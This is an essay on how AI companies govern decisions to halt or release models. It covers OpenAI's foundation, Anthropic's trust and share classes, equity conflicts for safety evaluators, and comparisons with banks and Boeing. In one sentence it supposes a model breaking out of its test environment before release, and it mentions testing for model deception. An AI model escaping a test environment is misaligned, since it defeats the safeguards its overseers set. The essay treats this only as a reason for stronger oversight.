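OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing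 out grants.

Delaware's conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, counting Kolter, who did not serve on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, shortly before the deadline. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. Two directors can't outvote the other directors, but they can hear what management tells the commercial board and ask the foundation to act on it.

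The foundation itself has a very large financial stake, because it owns 26 per cent of the company. At the valuation OpenAI used when it bought back staff shares in 2026, that is worth

0.26 × $852 billion = $221.5 billion

A halt that cut the company's value by 60 per cent would cost the foundation about $133 billion. Its directors would have far less to spend on charity, though they would not lose the money personally. This gives them the same unselfish motive for optimism that Anthropic's founders have because of their charitable pledges.

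### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic began with a separate trust instead of a charitable owner. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest". In 2023 the company created Class T, a class of stock that only the trust could hold. It let the trustees elect some of the directors, and was to let them elect a majority by 2027. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

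The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust wanted trustees to be accountable, so they allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority was to grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. According to the article, Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

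Critics focused on stockholders' power to change the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company's charter later provided some of the missing details. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two procedures from it for changing the trust's powers. The first required the support of half the Series A preferred stock, which early investors held, and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 85 per cent of all votes other than the trust's. Large investors with non-voting stock had no say in either.

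*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required three-quarters of the board to agree to weaken the trust. On a board of seven that means six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the trust would have had to vote in favor. This was a real obstacle, though the agreement that set up the trust remained unpublished.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic adopted a new charter for its listing in November 2026. The charter separates the right to profits from several different voting rights (prospectus; Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

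| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9 per cent of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the company's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
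| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Class F gives the founders far more votes than their ownership stake would. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so the company has roughly 17 billion shares. The founders own about 1.7 billion, or a tenth. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that such arrangements are common in technology companies and are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure.

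This protection is useful in a halt. Outside investors who wanted to punish the company for holding back a model could not vote out any director, because the founders and the trust elect all seven. They could sell their shares or sue, but the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation weigh other interests against those of investors.

The founders must vote the Class F share jointly. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same way as the Class A votes. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide any general vote. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1 per cent of the vote.

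The trust's board majority is a little less secure than it looks. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had chosen, left the board in May 2026, and one of the seven seats was still empty in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). That probably left the directors chosen by the trust with three of the six votes, enough to block a proposal, but they would have needed another director's vote to pass one. If the chief executive had opposed a halt, a tie would have let the work continue. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

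Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. A majority of the trustees appoints each new one, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. This keeps the founders and investors from formally choosing the trustees, though the founders helped select the first ones. It also means nobody outside the trust can easily correct a bad choice. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

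The short terms could also affect a trustee's judgement. A trustee who wanted to dismiss directors over a release might have to persuade colleagues who would soon decide whether to reappoint her. A single term of five or six years would give her less reason to please them.

### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On his reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic while Class F lasts, and the trust will run it only after enough founders have left.

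Other accounts describe narrower powers for the staff's shares. In September 2026 Business Standard carried a report that Class E would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that Class E votes on "specified protections". The prospectus's cover page refers only to limited matters. These descriptions could all be true, since one of the protections might be the trust itself, but they do not specify what majority an override would need or what it could change.

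Delaware law would ordinarily make an override difficult. A board normally has to propose a change to the company's charter before shareholders can vote on it. The founders elect only three of the seven directors, so if every seat were filled, they would need the support of at least one of the trust's four directors to propose a change. A class of shares also normally gets its own vote on a change that would take away its special rights, so the trust could veto its own abolition. But the 2023 arrangement was designed to let stockholders act without the trustees' agreement, and an override by founders and staff would presumably work similarly.

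The value of also requiring staff agreement depends on the size of the majority required. If a bare majority of the general vote were enough, the founders could change the trust alone, so the staff requirement would be a strong protection. If the old 85 per cent rule applied to the new shares, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9 that Class A holds, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes, and the staff requirement would add only a little more protection.

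The power to change the trust could also take several forms. Abolishing it would attract a lot of attention. Reducing the number of directors it elects from four to three would do almost as much to prevent a halt, but the company could describe that as a technical adjustment. Anyone judging the trustees' independence would want to know whether the founders and staff can make either change, and how much notice they must give.

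If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have the final say over the board only while either the founders or the staff are content with how they use that power. The trustees might still win a dispute with the founders if the staff sided with them.

### What a staff vote protects against

A staff vote could protect the mission from investors. If a large technology company wanted to buy Anthropic and abolish the trust, and the price tempted the founders, some employees would vote no, since many joined because they were worried about AI. They might also fear for their jobs under a new owner, which would give them a self-interested reason to protect the mission. Class E shares have no financial value of their own, so the number an employee had collected or sold would not affect her vote on the deal.

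The same vote would do much less to protect a halt. If the trust's directors stopped a model, the founders and staff would lose billions of dollars, and Mowshowitz thinks these same people could remove the trust's power. An employee with $5 million in shares might vote to remove it because they sincerely believed that the trustees had misunderstood the tests.

The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. Most protections for a company's mission guard against shareholders who sue or vote out directors, but the article argues that the people and businesses around a private AI company may be a greater threat. OpenAI is a good example because its investors had no vote in 2023, yet its staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. A formal staff vote would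 give employees a legal way to do the same.

A legal route might even be an improvement. A vote takes weeks, giving the trustees time to explain themselves and show staff the evidence, whereas OpenAI's directors faced an open letter that gained signatures by the hour. A secret ballot would also let staff support a halt without their colleagues knowing. But the trustees would know from the start that they could lose a vote, and might settle for a weaker safeguard to avoid one.

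How the company allocated votes would affect the result. Recent recruits would outnumber the people with the largest fortunes if every employee had one vote, but weighting votes by seniority or shareholding would give the most influence over a halt to the people with the most to lose from it.

There is a good argument for some kind of override. Trustees who choose their own successors could become lazy or pursue an eccentric idea of what is good for humanity. The law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral researcher Idan Reiter discuss this danger in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June. According to Governance Intelligence, they think an override limits the harm that insulated directors can do to investors, but may also make them less effective at pursuing safety. Fried also doubts that OpenAI's restructuring solved its underlying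 problem.

Delaying overrides could reduce this conflict. If an override took effect only after a year, founders and staff could still remove incompetent trustees, but not in time to reverse a halt of a few months. They would be voting on how the trustees had behaved over a longer period, and next week's share price would matter less to their decision. A one-year delay would help little if the trustees wanted to stop a line of work for a decade.

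### What the trustees know

Trustees without shares mostly have to rely on reports by people who own shares. Anthropic has consulted the trust about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has given trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. That is more information than OpenAI's directors had in 2022, when two of them learned from social media that ChatGPT had been released. But the trustees do not run the tests, and if staff unconsciously chose less revealing ones, a careful reader of their report would have trouble noticing.

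A disinterested decision-maker removes bias only from the final step of a decision. The hopeful researcher in the earlier example raised the alarm about a dangerous model 36 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for an unbiased researcher. An unbiased trustee who acted on every alarm from the hopeful researcher, but had no other source of information, would still stop the dangerous model only 36 per cent of the time.

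A trustee who knew the field well might notice more. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office in October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They have a lot of relevant experience, particularly in handling crises and giving technical advice, but none of them made a career in AI safety, the first field on Anthropic's list. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

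The trust once had more of that expertise. Christiano was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Someone with his background could ask why the company had tested for one kind of deception and not another, while a trustee from outside the field may have to ask the company whether its tests were adequate.

However, leading safety researchers often have friends or former colleagues at the companies and may hope to work there again, whereas Bernanke does not depend on an AI company for his next job. A trust could include both safety researchers and people from outside the field, or give less specialised trustees a small technical staff who would report to them and own no shares.

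A ban on shares also does not cover every financial interest. Two of the four trustees run non-profit organisations, and Anthropic's founders and staff are about to become some of the world's largest donors. A trustee could worry that a fall in the share price would reduce what her organisation, or others like it, might receive. That would be a conflict of interest, which the company could address by barring its shareholders from giving to organisations that trustees run.

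The trustees would not decide on a halt themselves. Popular AI reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and appoint or remove directors. The rule against a financial stake applies to the trustees, but listed American companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares. If Anthropic does so, the directors elected by the trust may have to decide on a halt that would reduce their own wealth, although a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars would matter less to them than $20 billion does to a founder.

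The trust has also chosen directors for experience outside AI. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Drug companies regularly abandon products after bad trial results, so his experience may be useful preparation for a halt. In his years running a large listed company, he would also have had to explain such decisions to shareholders.

It isn't clear that a decision to release a dangerous model would reach Anthropic's board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the directors on this. The directors could create one, since a board generally has authority over the executives, but doing so during a dispute might take days that the trustees would rather spend reviewing the evidence.

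### Whether these bodies have stopped anything

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, reversed after five days, is the best-known case of one of these bodies using its power against management. The board did not order a halt to AI development, and OpenAI's later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Sutskever did raise safety in the report he wrote for the directors, however, so the two cannot be separated completely.

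Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the same month the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Trustees may have objected to the change without success, or they may equally have read the arguments and agreed with them.

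A committee with no known vetoes may still be effective, because executives who expect it to refuse a risky release may fix the model before they ask. A committee that approved everything would have the same record. Amodei cited the delayed release of the Mythos model as evidence of Anthropic's caution, but he supported that delay, so it does not show what the trust could do if he opposed a delay.

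The companies could make these possibilities easier to distinguish without publishing trade secrets. Each year they could report how many releases the committee or board considered, how many it delayed, and how often it asked for changes that management resisted. A long series of approvals with no requests for changes would be a bad sign. A few substantial changes would be some evidence that the members were paying attention, even if they never halted a release.

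The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a cautionary example from outside AI. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the agreement kept an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded the next year by selling the brand's business in Israel to the local licensee, which continued the sales. The board sued, and the parties later settled. Fortune describes the arrangement as having ended in "spectacular failure", and counts Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only three companies to have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business.

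Unilever could get around the board without abolishing it, because it owned the assets and could sell them. An AI company's managers might similarly get around a halt on releases by using the model internally or letting a business partner use it. OpenAI's agreement with California expressly covers releases. A model could do harm before release, for instance by breaking out of a test environment, and a committee that could only forbid a public launch would act too late to prevent that.

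### Does the structure change what companies do?

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* compares the business structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet with what the companies do. The AI Now Institute published it on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Alphabet is a useful baseline because it is a conventional corporation. If a non-profit parent or a trust made a large difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should resolve conflicts between money and mission differently from Alphabet. Lévesque finds that all three resolve them in favour of financial interest, though in different ways.

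She attributes this to the cost of building AI. The companies need continual investment to train and run their systems, so it is unclear whether any of them has a good reason to put humanity first when that would hurt its finances. On her account, the problem arises well before a vote on a halt. A director who owns no shares may still approve a risky release because the company needs the revenue to survive.

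The companies partly agree with her in their own explanations. OpenAI's leaders defended their first restructuring plan by saying that the company needed more investment, and they regard money as a means to the mission. Anthropic says that its trust and legal form help directors balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. Both statements predate the report, and neither includes a case in which the structure led the company to give up a large profit.

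Three companies are too few to show that structure has no effect. They differ in age, leadership and sources of income, and all three had to succeed commercially to appear in the comparison. A company whose trustees regularly stopped profitable work might have fallen behind years ago. The structures were also built for rare emergencies, so companies that behave similarly in ordinary years could still behave differently in an extreme one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

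Directors may find it easy to avoid admitting a conflict. Profits appear in the accounts every quarter, but experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to humanity. A director who thinks a release will speed up cancer research can count that as a public benefit and conclude that the release serves both the mission and the share price. Tallarita sees the difficulty of making a social purpose enforceable as a reason for governments not to rely on the companies to regulate themselves.

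A trustee with no shares in Anthropic can still face financial pressure because of the company's contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The company expects to net about $117 billion from its share sales, which alone would cover payments at that rate for around 20 months. A trustee could therefore support a three-month halt without fearing for the company's survival, but before supporting a halt of several years, she would have to consider whether the company would go bankrupt and lose its safety researchers to rivals.

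Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it, so it makes the commitments that render a long halt unaffordable years before it sees the test results that might justify one. Contracts that let the company postpone deliveries or resell unneeded capacity would preserve the option to halt, at some extra cost. The trustees could ask the directors they elect to insist on such terms, but the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over the strategy that determines how much capacity the company buys.

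## Paying and placing internal safety reviewers

Trustees and directors who own no shares still depend on reports from staff who usually do. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Scholl observed that nearly everyone whose job was to sound the alarm at an AI company could lose a great deal of money by doing so. He argued that companies could avoid this by paying those people in cash.

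Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove most of their financial stake, but not all of it. The employee in the earlier examples stood to lose $3 million on her shares and $875,000 in earnings in a halt. Without the shares, she would lose only the earnings, which are less than a quarter of that total.

Switching evaluators' pay to cash also leaves them with the shares they already own. Because of the lock-up, an engineer who moved into a review job at Anthropic in December 2026 could have sold at most a tenth of her stock. To remove the conflict, the company would have to buy the rest at a price fixed in advance or delay her appointment until she had sold it.

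### Would colleagues listen?

In the discussion below Scholl's post, one participant favoured cash but raised the objection that alarms are more convincing from people who stand to lose money by raising them. Colleagues may also accept a painful decision more readily from someone who shares their losses, whereas evaluators on separate pay may look like members of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

The first part of the objection is right, though limited, as an example with invented figures shows. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. A reviewer without shares flags 65 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A reviewer with shares is more reluctant to raise the alarm, and flags 36 per cent of the dangerous models and 3 per cent of the safe ones.

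| | Alarms about dangerous models | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without shares | 65 | 90 | 42 per cent |
| Reviewer with shares | 36 | 27 | 57 per cent |

Managers would have good reason to take the shareholder's alarms more seriously, but she raises far fewer of them. If they acted on 90 per cent of her alarms, they would stop 32 dangerous models and hold back about 24 safe ones. Acting on half of the alarms from the reviewer without shares would stop as many dangerous models but hold back about 45 safe ones. Shares therefore help to stop dangerous models only if managers would otherwise ignore more than half of the warnings they get.

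Another participant replied that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that the reviewer's loyalty and personal losses make no difference, and that if they do matter, the company's risk management is broken. The first participant agreed, but did not expect AI companies' risk management to work that well.

That pessimism seems justified so far. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When test results are less conclusive, more depends on whether colleagues trust the person interpreting them.

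Whether a safety reviewer should own company shares also depends on whom they need to persuade. In comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), one reader suggested that employees are probably more persuasive to colleagues when everyone knows that a halt would hurt them all. Outsiders find it much harder to tell what is good for the company. Many already think that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so a warning from a shareholder may sound like advertising. An evaluator who has to convince a regulator or the public probably does better with no shares.

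### Cost and recruitment

Anthropic could afford to replace shares with cash for the small part of its staff that evaluates risk. A participant in the discussion of Scholl's post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large companies received $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, the switch would cost up to $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, but only about $60 million for 100. Anthropic could pay the smaller amount for many years out of the $117 billion it expected to net from its share sales.

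Keeping cash pay equal to stock pay over time is harder. If the share price rose fivefold, an evaluator who took $400,000 a year in cash instead of stock units would get $1.6 million a year less than a colleague who took the units. If the company made up the difference, her pay would depend on the share price again.

Paying reviewers in cash would tend to deter the optimists whom pay in shares attracts, leaving the company with reviewers who are less hopeful about its prospects. They could usefully balance the rest of the staff, but cash pay might also deter some of the people who best understand how fast the models are improving.

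A company could instead withhold equity from evaluators without replacing it. Someone on $850,000 would then get about $283,000. Carlsmith worries about this version because many strong researchers care somewhat about safety but also about money, and some would choose to work on making models more capable if safety jobs paid a third as much. For the same reason, he is unsure about informally pressuring safety staff to refuse their shares, which would amount to a very large voluntary pay cut.

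The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Scholl thought the most obvious examples were the company's leaders, its safety staff and its red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another participant would have preferred that no technical, policy or strategy employee hold shares in the profits, so that more people could assess the risks without a financial reason to play them down. This would cost much more and would apply to people who have little say over a release.

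A narrow definition has drawbacks too. One participant pointed out that it would make it harder to move into or out of the role. A researcher who wanted to spend a year on evaluations might have to give up her shares first, and could then return to her old team just as a new model raised the share price. Evaluators who expected to go back to equity pay would also care about the company's future. Barring evaluators from new share grants for a year or two after they leave the role would reduce this problem but make the role harder to fill.

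### Carlsmith's decision to take the equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. He thought that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race even if its competitors did not.

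Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and that shares could affect an employee's beliefs and preferences. He thought that refusing the equity would largely remove both effects, though a salary can also bias someone who is afraid to risk it by "making waves".

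He nevertheless decided to accept the equity for now, partly so that he could give money away. He also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He openly said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and to give up the equity later if his role or the state of AI changed enough.

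This is a more candid account than most employees give, and keeping personal spending low is a sensible precaution. The weak point is the plan to reconsider later. The case for giving up shares is strongest once an employee gains influence over a halt, but by then her shares may be worth many times what they were when she joined, and she would be making the decision as a shareholder. She could avoid some of this by writing down in advance which events would make her sell, such as a promotion to a job with a say over releases.

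Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they did not notice it influencing them at all when they argued for things that would cost the company money. A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The experiments by Moore and colleagues support this objection, since their participants badly underestimated their own bias. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. They thought that their friends, their secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being an insider biased them much more than the money did.

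Agents in Moore's study favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, so evaluators' bias may come more from their working relationships than from their pay. If so, paying them in cash instead of equity would leave most of the bias in place, and it would matter more whom they work with and who can promote or dismiss them.

### Pay that depends on AI going well

Some commenters on Scholl's post wanted to give evaluators a better kind of financial stake, rather than none. One suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safely and massively improving life.

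The incentives such equity creates would depend on the conditions for payment. Suppose it pays an evaluator $5 million in 2046 if AI has gone well by then, and she thinks a halt would raise the chance of that from 70 to 80 per cent. A halt would then raise her expected payout by $500,000. But if the equity pays only if her own company built the beneficial AI, and a halt would cut the chance of that from 40 to 10 per cent, the halt would lower her expected payout by $1.5 million. The second version would give her much the same incentive as ordinary shares.

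The main difficulty is deciding whether AI has gone well, and when to make that judgment. An AI system might behave perfectly for ten years and then fail, and people would disagree about whether a world with better medicine but mass unemployment was a success. The evaluator also needs money for rent in 2026, which a payment due in 2046 doesn't provide. If the company let her sell the windfall equity early, the price would depend on what buyers believed about AI, and she would again profit from reassuring them.

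Someone else proposed paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right, then awarding them a huge prize. A critic replied that this would exclude competent people with no other income, and that anyone who helped them in the meantime would gain influence over them. A deeper problem is that if the company holds back a model because of a warning, nobody finds out what the model would have done, so the warning can't be proved right.

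A company could more easily reward accurate forecasts of things it will soon observe, such as how often users bypass a safeguard in the first three months after release. Earlier experiments suggest that paying for accuracy helps only when extra effort produces a better answer, and here it probably would. The rewards would not cover the rare, catastrophic risks that matter most in a decision to halt, but a record of good forecasts on smaller questions would at least show which reviewers deserve a hearing on those risks.

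### How banks pay the people who check them

Banks faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. A risk officer who shared in a trading desk's profits had a reason to approve its trades. In 2009, the predecessor of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, issued international principles that call for risk-control staff to be independent, to have enough authority, and to be paid independently of the business areas they oversee. The European Banking Authority's guidelines add that control staff should receive mostly fixed pay, and that any bonus should depend on how well they do their own job.

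These rules allow a chief risk officer to own shares in the bank as a whole, as long as her pay does not depend on the particular business she checks. European law normally requires senior bank staff, including the heads of control functions, to take at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments.

That distinction works at a bank with dozens of businesses, because blocking one product will hardly move the share price. It would achieve much less at Anthropic, where new models drive nearly all of the business and a share in the company is close to a share in the model under review. Google DeepMind is more like a bank. If a halt cut Alphabet's share price by 10 per cent, a reviewer with $2 million in its shares would lose $200,000. If she held the same amount in a company that sold only AI and its price fell by 60 per cent, she would lose $1.2 million.

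The best evidence that strong risk officers make a difference comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007, over the years 1995 to 2010. For each bank and year they built an index from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
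- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They measured a bank's "tail risk" as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, which was 4.7 per cent across the sample. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, had a tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the following year, depending on the statistical method. The average fall would then be between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent. Banks with stronger controls before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

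Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but over the whole period the officer was an executive in only 40 per cent of cases and among the five best-paid in about 20 per cent. The index therefore largely measures rank, pay and attention from the board.

Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, even if the officer changes nothing. Some of their evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls in later years, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. A bank might also cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time after a bad year. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, and further tests suggested that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the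 whole result. But Ellul and Yerramilli consider the effects of a bank's attitude to risk and its risk officer's power very hard to separate, and think that both probably apply.

The study supports giving safety reviewers high rank and good pay. It provides no evidence on whether they should own shares, because the pay ratio excludes shares. It also measures losses to shareholders, who want to avoid them. An AI evaluator who warns of harm that would fall mostly on outsiders has fewer natural allies on the board than a risk officer who warns that the bank could lose money.

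### Boeing's certifying staff

Aviation is a closer parallel in one respect, because the reviewers act for the public while working for the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to certify designs on its behalf. Boeing pays these reviewers. Since 2009 it has also chosen them, and they have reported to its managers, whereas many of their predecessors dealt directly with the FAA.

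Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee investigated, and its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifying employees who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences for themselves if they reported it. The committee also found cases in which certifying employees had not passed important safety information on to the FAA.

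The survey doesn't show how often pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe design. Employees who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond, and some may have counted ordinary deadlines as pressure. But the second figure suggests that the first could be too low, because people who fear reporting pressure may also be wary of admitting it in a company survey.

Boeing's certifying staff mainly feared their managers, and being paid in cash would not have helped them. In late 2020, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with certification work, and Boeing moved the certifying staff into a separate reporting line. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that the new structure reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs. Independent reviewers therefore need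 someone outside the business to set their pay and protect their jobs, whatever form the pay takes.

Boeing's certifiers at least applied written standards and had a duty to a regulator that could withdraw their authority. An AI company's reviewers have less of both advantages. The company appoints them, can dismiss them, and writes most of the standards they apply.

### Who recommends a release

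Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has the company's internal subject-matter experts assess catastrophic risk. They draft a risk report, and colleagues comment on its methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

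The policy makes an exception when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This puts a check on the argument that staff may find most tempting. But the chief executive and the officer would presumably be the first to judge how heavily they had relied on it, and it could influence them even if they left it out of the report.

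Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports, and anyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. It also excludes people who live with, are related to or are in a relationship with anyone who works there. The policy has no such rule for the internal experts or for the two people who approve the reports. One of the two is Amodei, whose shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The other is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. Paying cash to the staff who write a risk report would not change the interests of the people who approve it.

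The officer's role also combines tasks that a bank would separate. The same person approves releases, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits the danger by letting staff complain to other people, including a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. It also shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who may notice weak arguments, though most of them presumably own shares. European banks cannot remove their head of risk without their supervisory board's approval. Anthropic's policy gives its officer no similar protection.

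Anthropic's own record shows why the choice of tests needs checking. In 2024 the company disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. That may well be true, and the company deserves credit for admitting the problem, but the people who made this judgment had a stake in the result.

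At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal councils for approval. Co-founder Shane Legg leads one council, and the chief operating officer co-chairs another. Scholl concluded in 2024, partly from job advertisements, that safety staff at all three companies received equity. None is known to have switched its reviewers from equity to cash since then.

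A company could copy the better features of banking without new legislation. It could pay cash to the people who write its risk reports, have a board committee set their pay and approve any dismissal, and, at almost no cost, let them send each report to the directors before the chief executive edits it.

### Stepping aside

When companies can't remove a conflict, they usually manage it through recusal or disclosure. Recusal means the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision. It works well when the conflict is unusual. If one reviewer's husband runs a firm that wants early access to a model, a colleague can take over the case.

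Conflicts of interest from shares are hard to avoid by replacing the reviewer, because nearly everyone at the company owns shares. If the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped aside, her deputy would probably own shares too, and would also worry about displeasing her boss. Excluding every shareholder would leave nobody who understood the model. If the company has some people without shares, it can still let them make the decision while shareholders present the evidence and answer questions.

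A person with a conflict of interest can also step back from a whole area of work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explained that his new role would give him no authority over grants. He did not expect his wife to give away all her shares, partly because their voting rights mattered to how the company was run. He added that he could not claim to be impartial while married to its president, "equity or no". He has since joined Anthropic.

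### Why disclosure can backfire

Karnofsky also regularly told people about his marriage at the start of meetings. Disclosure seems the least a person with a conflict of interest can do, and it lets listeners discount what they hear. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it works.

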